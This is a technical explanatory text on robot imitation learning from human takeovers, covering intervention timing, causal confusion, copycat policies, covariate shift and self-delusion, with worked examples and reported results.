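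On a physical one-tenth-scale car, Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. HG-DAgger needed less help to stop colliding in a sharp right turn, with 223 human-controlled steps compared with 311 for EIL. But its final policy weaved, and its jerkiness score, based on changes in steering angle, was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. They attribute the weaving to a dataset made up largely of abrupt recoveries.

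Spencer and colleagues told their human supervisor to intervene as consistently as possible. In simulation, they varied the supervisor's tolerance and found that both extremes slowed learning, because an overeager supervisor kept the car from making instructive mistakes and an overly passive one gave hardly any feedback. In a separate racing game, an automated expert gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first but then stopped improving, and Spencer and colleagues expect novice supervisors to have a similar effect.

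### A model of the decision to intervene

In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) replace the fixed threshold with a probability. They argue that a person decides whether to take over by comparing the action they would take with the action they expect from the robot. The person has to guess the robot's action because it hasn't happened yet. If a robot arm is moving fast toward a glass jar at the edge of a counter, most people will step in. They are less likely to step in if the jar is plastic, because a mistake would do less damage.

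Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) now be the value of an action, with higher numbers better, and let π̂ be the person's mental model of the robot. A person whose own choice would be *a* takes over with probability

Φ( *Q*(*s*, *a*) − E<sub>*a*′∼π̂</sub>[*Q*(*s*, *a*′)] − *c* )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and *c* is the effort of intervening. This is a probit model, a standard tool for yes-or-no choices.

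The robot doesn't know *Q*. Korkmaz and Bıyık get around this by assuming that people choose actions with probability proportional to exp *Q*(*s*, *a*). The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between their log-probabilities under the human's policy π<sub>*h*</sub>:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′) = log π<sub>*h*</sub>(*a* | *s*) − log π<sub>*h*</sub>(*a*′ | *s*)

Substituting this into the model and averaging over the human's possible choices gives a takeover probability that depends only on π<sub>*h*</sub>, π̂ and *c*. Suppose that at step 76 the operator would steer toward the handle with probability 0.95 and drift wide with probability 0.05, and that *c* is 2. The log-probabilities differ by log 19, about 2.9. The probability that the operator takes over is about 79 percent if they expect the robot to drift wide and about 2 percent if they expect it to steer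 toward the handle.

MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the human's mental model and one for the human's policy, which becomes the robot's new policy. The first part of the loss measures how well the networks predict whether a takeover occurs at each step, and the second measures how well the policy predicts the human's actions during takeovers. Steps without a takeover affect the policy only through the first part, so MILE never directly copies the robot's old actions.

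In simulation, Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius and a reinforcement learning method called RLIF on four tasks. MILE had only 15 episodes of data, and the other methods had an equal number of interventions. MILE did best or tied for best on all four tasks. However, the simulated humans decided when to intervene by the same formula that MILE assumes, which gave MILE an advantage it might not have with real people.

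The test on a real robot is therefore more informative. The robot had to put an octagonal block through a tightly fitting hole. Its starting policy could not complete the task, so copying the robot's unsupervised steps should help least here. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, MILE succeeded 80 percent of the time, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius barely improved.

Ten people then supervised the same robot while Korkmaz and Bıyık checked how well the model predicted their takeovers. The participants were in control about 30 to 40 percent of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicts "no takeover" and better than an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. Most participants also rated its effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate. The participants were aged 20 to 28 and had just watched three runs of the starting policy,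 so they had a reasonable idea of what the robot would do. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model assumes the supervisor has an accurate mental picture of the robot. It also uses only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

### Takeovers as rewards: RLIF and Q-OIL

EIL and MILE both treat the human's corrections as good examples. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption because noticing a mistake is often easier than fixing it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right to step in, but the car shouldn't learn to slam on the brakes. RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the last robot action before a takeover and 0 to everything else, then uses reinforcement learning to train the robot to avoid takeovers. The method needs no description of the task, only a supervisor who is more likely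 to step in when the robot acts badly.

Luo and colleagues simulated supervisors with poor skills but good judgement. These supervisors intervened about 95 percent of the time when a separate reference value function rated their action clearly above the robot's, and about 5 percent of the time otherwise. On a walking task, RLIF trained a policy to 103 percent of the reference score with a supervisor who could reach only about 20 percent. HG-DAgger reached 12 percent with an equally skilled supervisor, and RLIF reached only 19 percent when interventions came at random.

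This result depends heavily on the reference value function, which supplies better judgement than the supervisor's own actions contain. Performance fell when Luo and colleagues made the function less accurate. Real people can also judge well enough, at least on short tasks with an expert watching. On a real arm with a human supervisor, RLIF reached 100 percent success at inserting a peg after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes, and 95 percent at unfolding a cloth after seven rounds.

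Teegavarapu and colleagues found less support for RLIF's assumption in their eight-person study, in which people responded to stalled progress more than to single bad actions. The corrections were also imperfect. After a typical human action during a takeover, the task would take 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30 percent of takeovers, the robot ended further from success than it started. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, also treats interventions as data of mixed quality, because such robots are hard to operate remotely.

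Their own method, Q-OIL, therefore treats a correction as a suggestion about where to explore. It adds a small bonus to the reward for each human-controlled step, but uses the ordinary task reward to evaluate the human's approach. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus gradually disappears from the data.

The bonus creates its own contamination problem, because rewarding the rescue also raises the value of the mistake that led to it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per step, success earns a reward of 1, and Q-OIL's bonus is its usual 0.025. If values follow the recorded mug run, the bonuses for the 40 human steps add about 0.82 to the value of step 90, where the gripper has just missed, while the eventual success adds only 0.33.

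Q-OIL prevents this by training two value functions. With *r* for the task reward, *b* for the bonus and γ for the discount factor, their training targets are

task value: *r* + γ *Q*<sub>task</sub>(*s*′, *a*′)

optimistic value: *r* + *b* + γ *Q*<sub>task</sub>(*s*′, *a*′)

The policy follows the optimistic value, but both targets use the task value for everything after the current step. So a human-controlled step gets its own bonus, but none of that bonus reaches the robot's step before it. When Teegavarapu and colleagues merged the two functions, performance fell as the bonus grew. When they kept the functions separate, performance remained stable across a fiftyfold range of bonuses.

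The same leak may have hurt the implicit Q-learning baseline in the Sirius experiments. Liu and colleagues gave it a reward of +0.25 for each intervention step, −0.25 for each of the 15 steps before, and +1 for success. Before discounting, the mug run would earn 10 − 3.75 + 1 = 7.25, and a successful run that needed no help would earn 1. They found that this reward worked better than a reward for success alone, so the leak can't have been the baseline's only problem.

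Teegavarapu and colleagues then used Q-OIL to improve pretrained vision-language-action models on two-armed robots, and compared it with the same kind of reinforcement learning with cloned interventions but no bonus. On putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL succeeded in 50 percent of 30 trials and the comparison method in none. On pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 70 percent of 10 trials and the comparison method in 30 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. Q-OIL also needed less help during training. On the bottle task, the human was in control 18 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the other method.

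### What a two-second delay does

A lot can happen in the two seconds, or 15 robot actions, that Liu and colleagues allow for reaction time. Suppose that the robot makes a wrong turn, pauses, and is already correcting itself when the operator takes over:

| Time before takeover | What the robot does | Blame if the last 5 steps count as bad | Blame if the last 15 steps count as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
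| 3.0–2.0 s | approaches the mug correctly | none | none |
| 2.0–1.3 s | turns the wrong way | none | blamed |
| 1.3–0.7 s | pauses | none | blamed |
| 0.7–0 s | moves back toward the handle | blamed | blamed |

The short window marks the mistake as good and the recovery as bad. The long window correctly marks the mistake as bad, but it also marks ten harmless or useful steps as bad. If the operator takes four seconds to step in instead of two, the mistake falls outside the long window too.

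The damage depends on how a method treats the steps it labels as bad. Sirius gives them zero weight, so mislabeling a good step loses one training example. EIL penalizes them, which pushes the policy away from the movement that would have fixed the problem. IWR has no window of steps to mislabel, but it copies the wrong turn no matter how quickly the operator reacts. MILE is vulnerable because it predicts takeovers from the current state. It treats the lack of a takeover during the wrong turn as mild approval and links the takeover to the recovery.

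RLIF puts its entire penalty on the last step before a takeover, but reinforcement learning can carry the penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of −1 still counts as about −0.87 fourteen steps earlier. If wrong turns regularly lead to takeovers and correct turns don't, the learner can learn which turn to avoid, though this takes many runs of both kinds. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise training in simulation, RLIF failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. Q-OIL tolerates delay best in principle because it never treats the steps before a takeover as mistakes, but it needs a reliable signal of task success.

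Delay also harms methods that ignore timing, because a later takeover shows less about how to avoid the mistake. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained HG-DAgger on equally large sets of automated interventions for a simulated humanoid. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones, and the long delays roughly tripled the rate at which runs ended early.

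The remedy is to ask the supervisor afterwards how late each takeover was. People are bad at estimating delays in seconds, so the scale has four levels, from a minor slip to a crash the supervisor failed to prevent. Each level represents how much accumulated error the supervisor tolerated. The method then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover at level 3 must be worse than one that passed without a takeover at level 2. But a stretch that led to a takeover at level 1 can't be ranked against one that passed without a takeover at level 3, because a supervisor with level 3 tolerance might have let both pass. From the valid comparisons, the method learns a score for how bad each action is.

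With human supervisors on a simulated highway, the results were:

| Method | Distance (simulator units) | Runs ending in a crash or off course |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 100% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| delay-aware method, planned delay levels | 706 | 58% |
| delay-aware method, supervisor's own ratings | 928 | 34% |

The planned levels are those Zhu and colleagues asked supervisors to aim for, so they describe the actual delays only roughly. Even these rough labels helped, though part of the advantage came from extra unsupervised runs. Without those runs, the delay-aware method ended 50 percent of its runs early. The benefit was smaller at a simulated roundabout. At an intersection, the method had somewhat fewer crashes than HG-DAgger but completed the turn about equally often.

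EIL did badly on the highway because it treated too many actions as good. Its policy drove faster than any other and never finished a run safely. Marking all 30 steps before a takeover as bad didn't work either, because many of those steps were fine.

### Needless takeovers and misplaced trust

No single window suits everyone, because people wait for different reasons. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes interviews with people who supervised mobile robots. Novices relied on clear signs, such as a robot that had stopped, and one participant waited to let the robot solve the problem alone. Some novices stepped in earlier as they gained experience, so the right window can change even for one person.

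Takeovers are hard to predict even with a model built from human data. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted a rule that predicts a takeover when the robot has recently lost progress. On new data from their participants, it identified 61 percent of the intervention steps, but only 18 percent of the steps it flagged were real interventions. A rule based on single bad actions, like the one Luo and colleagues used for their simulated supervisors, identified 45 percent, and 11 percent of the steps it flagged were real interventions. The progress rule is still useful for choosing between algorithms, since it ranked six of them in the same order as tests with people did, but it leaves most of the variation in individual decisions unexplained.

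Needless takeovers do the most harm to methods that penalise the robot for them. If an operator takes over because they prefer to grasp the mug from the left, RLIF and EIL mark a good approach from the right as a mistake. Sirius loses 15 good steps and heavily weights the operator's alternative. Q-OIL gives the alternative a small bonus, and the robot can return to its own approach if that earns more task reward.

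Overtrust has the opposite effect, because the operator lets mistakes pass without taking over. In the MILE example, an operator who expects the robot to steer correctly nine times out of ten has only about a 4 percent chance of taking over, even while the robot is drifting. MILE could represent this if it were given the operator's level of trust in the robot, but Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the operator's expectations are accurate.

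An uninterrupted stretch is stronger evidence that the robot acted correctly if the supervisor catches most mistakes. Suppose a robot makes a mistake in 10 percent of stretches and the supervisor needlessly interrupts 5 percent of the good ones. If the supervisor catches nine mistakes out of ten, only about 1 percent of the uninterrupted stretches contain a mistake. If the supervisor has grown complacent and catches four out of ten, the figure is about 7 percent, not much below the 10 percent expected with no supervisor.

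## The brake light and the copied action: causal confusion in imitation learning

A policy can learn the right actions for the wrong reasons, even from corrections with perfect labels and timing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains this with two neural networks that clone the same human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but the one that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives badly.

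### How a brake light makes driving worse

A pedestrian steps into the road, so the driver brakes, which turns on the brake light. In the next frame the pedestrian is usually still there, so the driver is still braking. In the causal graph, arrows run from the pedestrian to the driver's action and from that action to the light in the next frame, but no arrow runs from the light to the driver's next action. The light and the continued braking occur together only because both depend on what happened a moment earlier.

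Suppose that a recording has 1,000 frames and five pedestrians, and that the driver brakes for 20 frames each time. The light shows what the driver did in the previous frame:

| Pedestrian | Light | Driver | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | off | starts braking | 5 |
| present | on | keeps braking | 95 |
| gone | on | releases the brake | 5 |
| absent | off | keeps driving | 895 |

The driver brakes in 95 percent of the frames in which the light is on. If someone switched the light on at random moments, the driver would ignore it and brake in 10 percent of those frames, the same rate as in the whole recording. In the notation of causal inference, *p*(brake | light on) = 0.95, but *p*(brake | do(light on)) = 0.10.

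Suppose that the network misjudges whether a pedestrian is present in 2 percent of frames. Without the light, its most accurate rule is to brake whenever it detects a pedestrian, which matches the driver 98 percent of the time. With the light, the most accurate rule is not to brake while the light is off, even if the network detects a pedestrian, because false alarms outnumber frames in which the driver is starting to brake by about 18 to 5. This rule matches the driver in 99.3 percent of frames, but a car that follows it never brakes, because the light is off when a pedestrian appears and only braking can turn it on.

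Real networks show the same pattern. In an earlier experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V, which de Haan and colleagues cite, one network saw the car's recent path and another did not:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| prediction error (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but all three driving measures favour the network that predicted less well.

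### Searching for the inputs that matter

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to find out by trial which inputs the expert's actions depend on. If the observation has *n* variables, each may or may not be a cause, so there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible causal graphs. A list *G* of *n* ones and zeros describes each graph. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a single network to imitate the expert under every graph. For each training example, the procedure draws a random *G* and sets the excluded inputs to zero. The resulting policy is π<sub>*G*</sub>(*X*) = *f*(*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*), where *X* is the observation and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.
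2. Score some of the graphs. One way is to let π<sub>*G*</sub> act for an episode and record the total reward. The other is to collect states in which the candidate policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and check which candidates agree with the expert.
3. Fit a linear regression that gives each input a weight, depending on whether including it raised or lowered the score. The next graphs to try are more likely to include inputs with high weights.
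4. Keep the most probable graph.

The regression assumes that each input helps or hurts independently of the others. This assumption makes the search feasible, since 30 variables allow more than a billion graphs.

Recordings alone would not have been enough to identify the causes of the expert's actions. In MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action. An irrelevant variable shared 0.65 bits, more than one of the true causes, so correlation could not identify it as irrelevant.

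The experiments used three Atari games, a simulated hopping robot and MountainCar. To create a false cue, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observation, displaying it as a small number on the screen in the Atari games. Cloned policies then needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy trained with the number predicted the expert's actions more accurately but scored lower than the policy trained without it.

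When the candidate policies were free to act, the search found the correct inputs for MountainCar and the hopping robot within tens of episodes. For the games, a separate network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 variables. In Pong and UpNDown, the search then matched a policy that had never seen the number, and in Enduro it improved the results. Expert queries worked on MountainCar and the hopping robot. To do as well, DAgger needed hundreds of labels for MountainCar and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. Expert queries did not work on the games, perhaps because a policy's agreement with the expert is a poor predictor of its score.

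The method also needs inputs that separate the cue from the cause, but a robot's camera image mixes them together. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's variables so that each one mixed several quantities, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

### Copying the previous action

In robots, the most common false cue is probably the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call reliance on this cue the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. If a recording shows a driver waiting at a red light and then setting off, a rule that repeats the previous action matches the driver in every frame except the one where the driver switches from the brake to the throttle. But a car that follows this rule never sets off, because it keeps braking.

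The problem arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the previous action from what it sees. Two consecutive camera frames are often enough, because they show how the robot has just moved.

Wen and colleagues looked for action copying in policies cloned from experts on six simulated robots. They hid the robots' velocities, so a policy needed at least two observations to determine how its robot was moving. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. For all six robots, the network predicted the cloned policy's actions more accurately than the expert's, with eight times lower error for the hopping robot. A simulated walker kept one knee extended until it fell over, and some policies for a running robot never started to move.

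Their remedy trains three networks together. An encoder turns the observations into features, and a decoder predicts the next action from those features. The third network, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action from the features, while the encoder is trained to prevent this.

The next action usually resembles the previous one, so erasing everything about the previous action would also erase information needed to predict the next. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action. Because this already gives it the information the two actions share, the encoder removes only what the next action doesn't reveal about the previous one. Formally, the encoder maximises *H*(*a*<sub>*t*−1</sub> | *e*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>), the uncertainty about the previous action that remains when the features *e*<sub>*t*</sub> and the next action are known. A further penalty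 limits how much information the features can carry.

The average rewards on four of the tasks were:

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |

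DAgger could query the expert for 1,000 labels, or 500,000 on the humanoid, while the adversarial method used only the original demonstrations. On the hopping robot, using the adversary without the extra penalty increased the error in predicting the expert's next action about tenfold but more than doubled the reward. Choosing between these policies by prediction error would therefore have favored the one with the lower reward.

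Wen and colleagues did not get a significant improvement when the observations were images. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, found a method that works with images. It splits the policy into two streams. The first takes the recent frames and learns to predict only the change in action, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> − *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. The second takes the current frame and the first stream's features, and predicts the full action. Training the second stream does not alter the first, so it cannot bring the previous action back into the first stream's features.

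In 100 hours of simulated driving, the action barely changed in 69 percent of steps, so a policy can do well by repeating the previous action. If the policy has to predict the change in action instead, copying is useless, and it has to find whatever made the driver do something different.

They tested the policies on 25 routes in each of four kinds of weather, in dense traffic and a familiar town:

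| Method | Routes completed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| current image only | 13.1 |
| image history | 34.1 |
| image history with the adversarial remedy | 31.2 |
| DAgger, with 150,000 expert labels | 42.7 |
| residual-action method | 52.0 |

History helped here because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. But it also led to copying, and in many of the failures with plain history, the car stopped for an obstacle and never set off again.

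Chuang and colleagues then tested directly for copying. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to drive on, and replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one, so the car appeared to be standing still. The policy with plain history chose to stop in 41 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for the residual-action method. Only the history had changed, so it must have caused the stops. Some of the stops may have been sensible, since frozen frames also make the surrounding traffic look stationary.

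Removing the previous action is not always the right remedy. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that older policies, which output a single best guess, still copied past actions too much. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, had the opposite problem, with actions that depended on earlier ones 10 to 100 times less than the expert's did. Training these policies to predict past actions along with future ones tripled the success rate of those with long histories, on average. Measuring how much a policy's actions depend on earlier ones can therefore help in choosing a remedy.

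### The same history with a new destination

Copying can be hard to detect in ordinary driving data because a car's next few seconds depend heavily on how it was already moving. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, therefore kept the first second of each scene and changed the destination. From 3,888 scenes in Waymo's public driving data, they made 9,096 tests in which the car might have to turn left, turn right, change lanes or go straight after the same start. The tests run in closed loop, meaning the planner's actions determine its next inputs.

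| Planner | Destinations | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation | original | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| imitation | expanded set | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| imitation, with help | expanded set | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| reinforcement learning | expanded set | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| both combined | expanded set | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

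The imitation planner proposes six paths and normally follows the likeliest one. The help consisted of choosing the path that ended nearest the destination.

It is hard to tell how much of the drop from 51 to 21 percent is due to copying. The imitation planner did not receive the destination as an input, so even if it had a perfect model of the road, it would often have gone somewhere else. The combined planner did receive the destination, an advantage unrelated to copying.

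Zhou and colleagues' figures support their claim that the combination is more adaptable, but not their claim that it is safer. Collisions and road departures together rose from 24.5 percent of runs to 49.1 percent, though part of this increase is because the car got stuck less often and so had more chances to crash.

### The covariate-shift reply

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), by some of the researchers behind EIL, argues that most of these failures are covariate shift, made worse by feedback from the learner's actions to its inputs, and don't need a causal explanation.

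They point out that the learner can observe every variable in de Haan and colleagues' causal graph. In the brake-light example, once you know whether a pedestrian is present, the light adds no information about what the driver will do. A network that could always recognise pedestrians, and had enough examples of all four rows of the table, would learn the correct rule even with the light in view. The learner fails because its data or abilities are limited, and because its errors occur in situations that it then meets much more often than the expert did.

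The example shows how large this effect can be. Frames with a pedestrian and no light make up 0.5 percent of the recording. For a car that never brakes, they make up 10 percent of the drive, which is 20 times as much. If *C* is the largest such ratio for any state, the cost of cloning obeys

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + min(*TCu*ε, *T*²ε)

where ε is the error rate on the expert's states and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the DAgger bounds. The bound grows linearly with the length of the task, but a large *C* can still make it useless.

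Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Enough demonstrations bring ε to zero, and the shift does no harm.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the learner cannot represent the expert exactly, but the expert sometimes visits every state that the learner will reach. A simulator can then show which states the learner visits most, and training can give more weight to the demonstrations from those states. No new expert labels are necessary.
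- In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert and also reaches states that the expert never visited. There is nothing to reweight, so someone has to ask the expert.

The brake-light example belongs to the Goldilocks regime. If training counts 20 times each of the five frames in which the driver starts to brake, the driver brakes in about 84 percent of the weighted frames where a pedestrian is detected and the brake light is off. The most accurate rule in those frames is then to brake.

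As evidence, Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven standard control tasks with 25 demonstrations each. Cloning did about as well as the expert on most of them. For example, it scored 5,349 on Walker2d compared with the expert's 5,496, although it scored only 3,353 on a four-legged robot compared with 4,186. These standard tasks had no added false cue, so the results mainly show that the usual benchmarks are easy. Spencer and colleagues also report that cloning gave reasonable results in de Haan and colleagues' experiments with better optimisation and different networks. That fits de Haan and colleagues' finding that on some tasks the false cue only increased the number of demonstrations needed.

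A more recent experiment also suggests that coverage is the main problem. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password, which requires keeping track of how many buttons it has pressed. They then added a training target that forced the network to predict this number. The network's predictions improved on new expert recordings. On the robot's own runs, however, the network's accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent, and the robot's success rate fell from 56 to 19 percent. Training the network to predict the relevant variable did not help, because it inferred that variable from details that were reliable only in expert recordings.

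Their own remedy is to show the policy only a few important past frames, such as the moment a button is pressed. Runs that differ only in irrelevant details then look alike, so the demonstrations cover more of the situations the robot will meet. On four real tasks, this method raised success rates by 70 percent over the best alternative.

### When fresh expert labels cure the problem

Both accounts predict that a policy can match held-out expert data and still drive badly, so this symptom doesn't tell them apart. They differ most clearly when the expert responds to something the learner can't see:

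| Change to training | If the learner can see the cause | If the cause is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| more demonstrations and a better network | can cure the problem | may not cure it, even with unlimited data |
| more weight on states the learner visits | works if the expert visited them too | cannot separate cases that look the same |
| expert labels in the learner's own states | work if mistakes are recoverable | work if the history also reveals the cause in time |

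Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden common cause would create a true causal problem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the brake-light example this way, with a road hazard the learner can't observe causing both the braking and the light. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether hidden causes are typical. Covariate shift is the better explanation when a pedestrian is in plain view, but it is less convincing when a robot's operator can see behind an object that blocks the camera.

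Expert labels help because they separate the cue from the action. Suppose the car that never brakes drives another 1,000 frames in a simulator, again with five pedestrians, while an expert labels every frame. The light stays off throughout, so the new data contain 100 frames with a pedestrian, no light and the label "brake". When training combines the old and new data, 74 percent of the frames with a detected pedestrian and the light off are labeled "brake", so the most accurate rule in those frames is to brake.

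Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested the harder case with a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, but the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Adding the last five steps of history made the cloned policy worse, while DAgger did not decline sharply. The paper also proves that a learner trained on its own states can match the expert's average performance in the long run if the history eventually reveals the hidden information and the learner can recover from early mistakes. Cloning has no such guarantee, partly because of self-delusion, in which a learner treats its own past actions as evidence of what the expert knew.

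### False cues in takeover records

In a recording of a takeover, the operator's hand may be in view, the arm may jerk at the handover, or the robot may pause while the operator gets ready. Each of these cues predicts a correction, so a policy could learn to correct its mistakes only when one of them is present. This is an inference from the experiments above, which did not test these three cues in takeover records. The closest evidence is in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), where a policy trained only on interventions exploited the absence of a cage that had surrounded the robot in earlier recordings.

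An operator's hand or a jerk at handover would act like the brake light, since neither occurs when the robot works alone. A pause is different because the robot can also pause by itself. If operators usually hold the arm still for a second before they correct it, a policy that sees its recent history might copy the stillness and get stuck. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) found that cloned policies often stop moving where the expert data contain small movements. This is consistent with policies copying pauses, but the difficulty of those parts of the task could also explain it.

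Some pauses are useful cues. If people take over mainly after a stall, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, a policy is roughly right to try something new when it stalls. But it may also wait for a stall before correcting a mistake that was visible earlier.

Human takeovers should also break a false correlation more slowly than DAgger's labels do. In the brake-light example, DAgger labels 20 frames per encounter, all with the light off. With HG-DAgger, the human takes over and brakes, and the light comes on in the next frame, so each takeover adds one braking frame with the light off and 19 with it on, much like the original demonstrations. If the human keeps control only while braking, it takes 14 takeovers, compared with one DAgger encounter, before the most accurate rule is to brake for a detected pedestrian when the light is off.

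Researchers could test for these cues by changing one at a time. They could paste an operator's hand into images from autonomous runs, or mask it in images from takeovers, and check whether the policy's proposed action changes. For pauses, they could use the design in *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026), which freezes one arm of a two-armed robot for one to four seconds and compares how long the other arm takes with and without the pause, from the same starting state. The other arm's policy depends on the first arm's timing if the other arm finishes one second later for every second of pause, and doesn't if there is no delay.

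In a similar experiment, researchers could freeze a robot mid-task, with no operator involved, and record whether it carries on, starts an unnecessary correction or stays still. Control labels would help them choose which moments to test. But if the policy also received those labels as an input, it could learn to rely on them, as a driving policy can learn to rely on the brake light.

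## The prize and the frog: mistaking one's own actions for an expert's

When an expert knows something that the record leaves out, the expert's actions reveal part of it. A policy trained on such records learns to use past actions as clues to the missing information. When the policy runs alone, the past actions are its own and reveal nothing, but it still treats them as clues. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and explains it with a two-box game.

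### Two boxes

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. The records show only which box the expert opened and what was in it, so half of them read "box 1, prize", half read "box 2, prize", and none contains a frog.

A model trained on these records predicts the expert's games as well as possible. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with probability 1.

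Now the model plays by itself. It has no reason to prefer either box, so it picks one at random, say box 1, and adds that choice to the history. Let θ be the box with the prize and *a* the box opened. Bayes' rule gives

*P*(θ = 1 | *a* = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model therefore predicts a prize with probability 1, and it would have predicted the same if it had chosen box 2. In reality, it finds a frog half the time.

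The mistake lies in the numbers 1 and 0, which are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2. The model chose at random, so the probability of opening box 1 was 1/2 in both cases:

*P*(θ = 1 | do(*a* = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The do() marks an action that somebody set without regard to its usual causes. Opening box 1 leads to a prize if the prize is there and to a frog otherwise, so the correct forecast is

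*P*(prize | do(*a* = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same distinction with a lawn sprinkler. A running sprinkler is evidence about the season, because people water their lawns more at some times of year. If you turn the sprinkler on yourself, you learn nothing about the season, although the pavement still gets wet.

In causal inference, an action set in this way is an intervention, which is almost the opposite of a human takeover. The model intervenes in this causal sense when it opens a box at random, even though nobody has taken over. If a human who knows where the prize is takes over, their choice depends on the prize's location, so the model should treat that choice as ordinary evidence.

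### Why feedback may not correct the mistake

In longer tasks, self-delusion also affects what the model does next. Ortega and colleagues show this with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The model has to imitate the expert without knowing which arm is best.

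The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. A payout is three times as likely from the best arm, and a loss is a third as likely. After each pull, the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other arm, therefore change as follows:

| Result | Model treats its own pull as evidence | Model treats its own pull as a causal intervention |
|---|---|---|
| payout | × 18 | × 3 |
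| no payout | × 2 | × ⅓ |

If the model treats its own pull as evidence that the arm is good, one losing pull raises the probability it assigns to that arm being the best from 20 to 33 percent. The probability should instead fall to about 8 percent.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls for each version of the model. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, two runs settled on a wrong arm. In one of them, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, though it paid out only five times. When the model treated its pulls as causal interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. The repetition in the first version resembles the copycat problem, but here the model repeats an action because it treats having chosen it as evidence that it was right.

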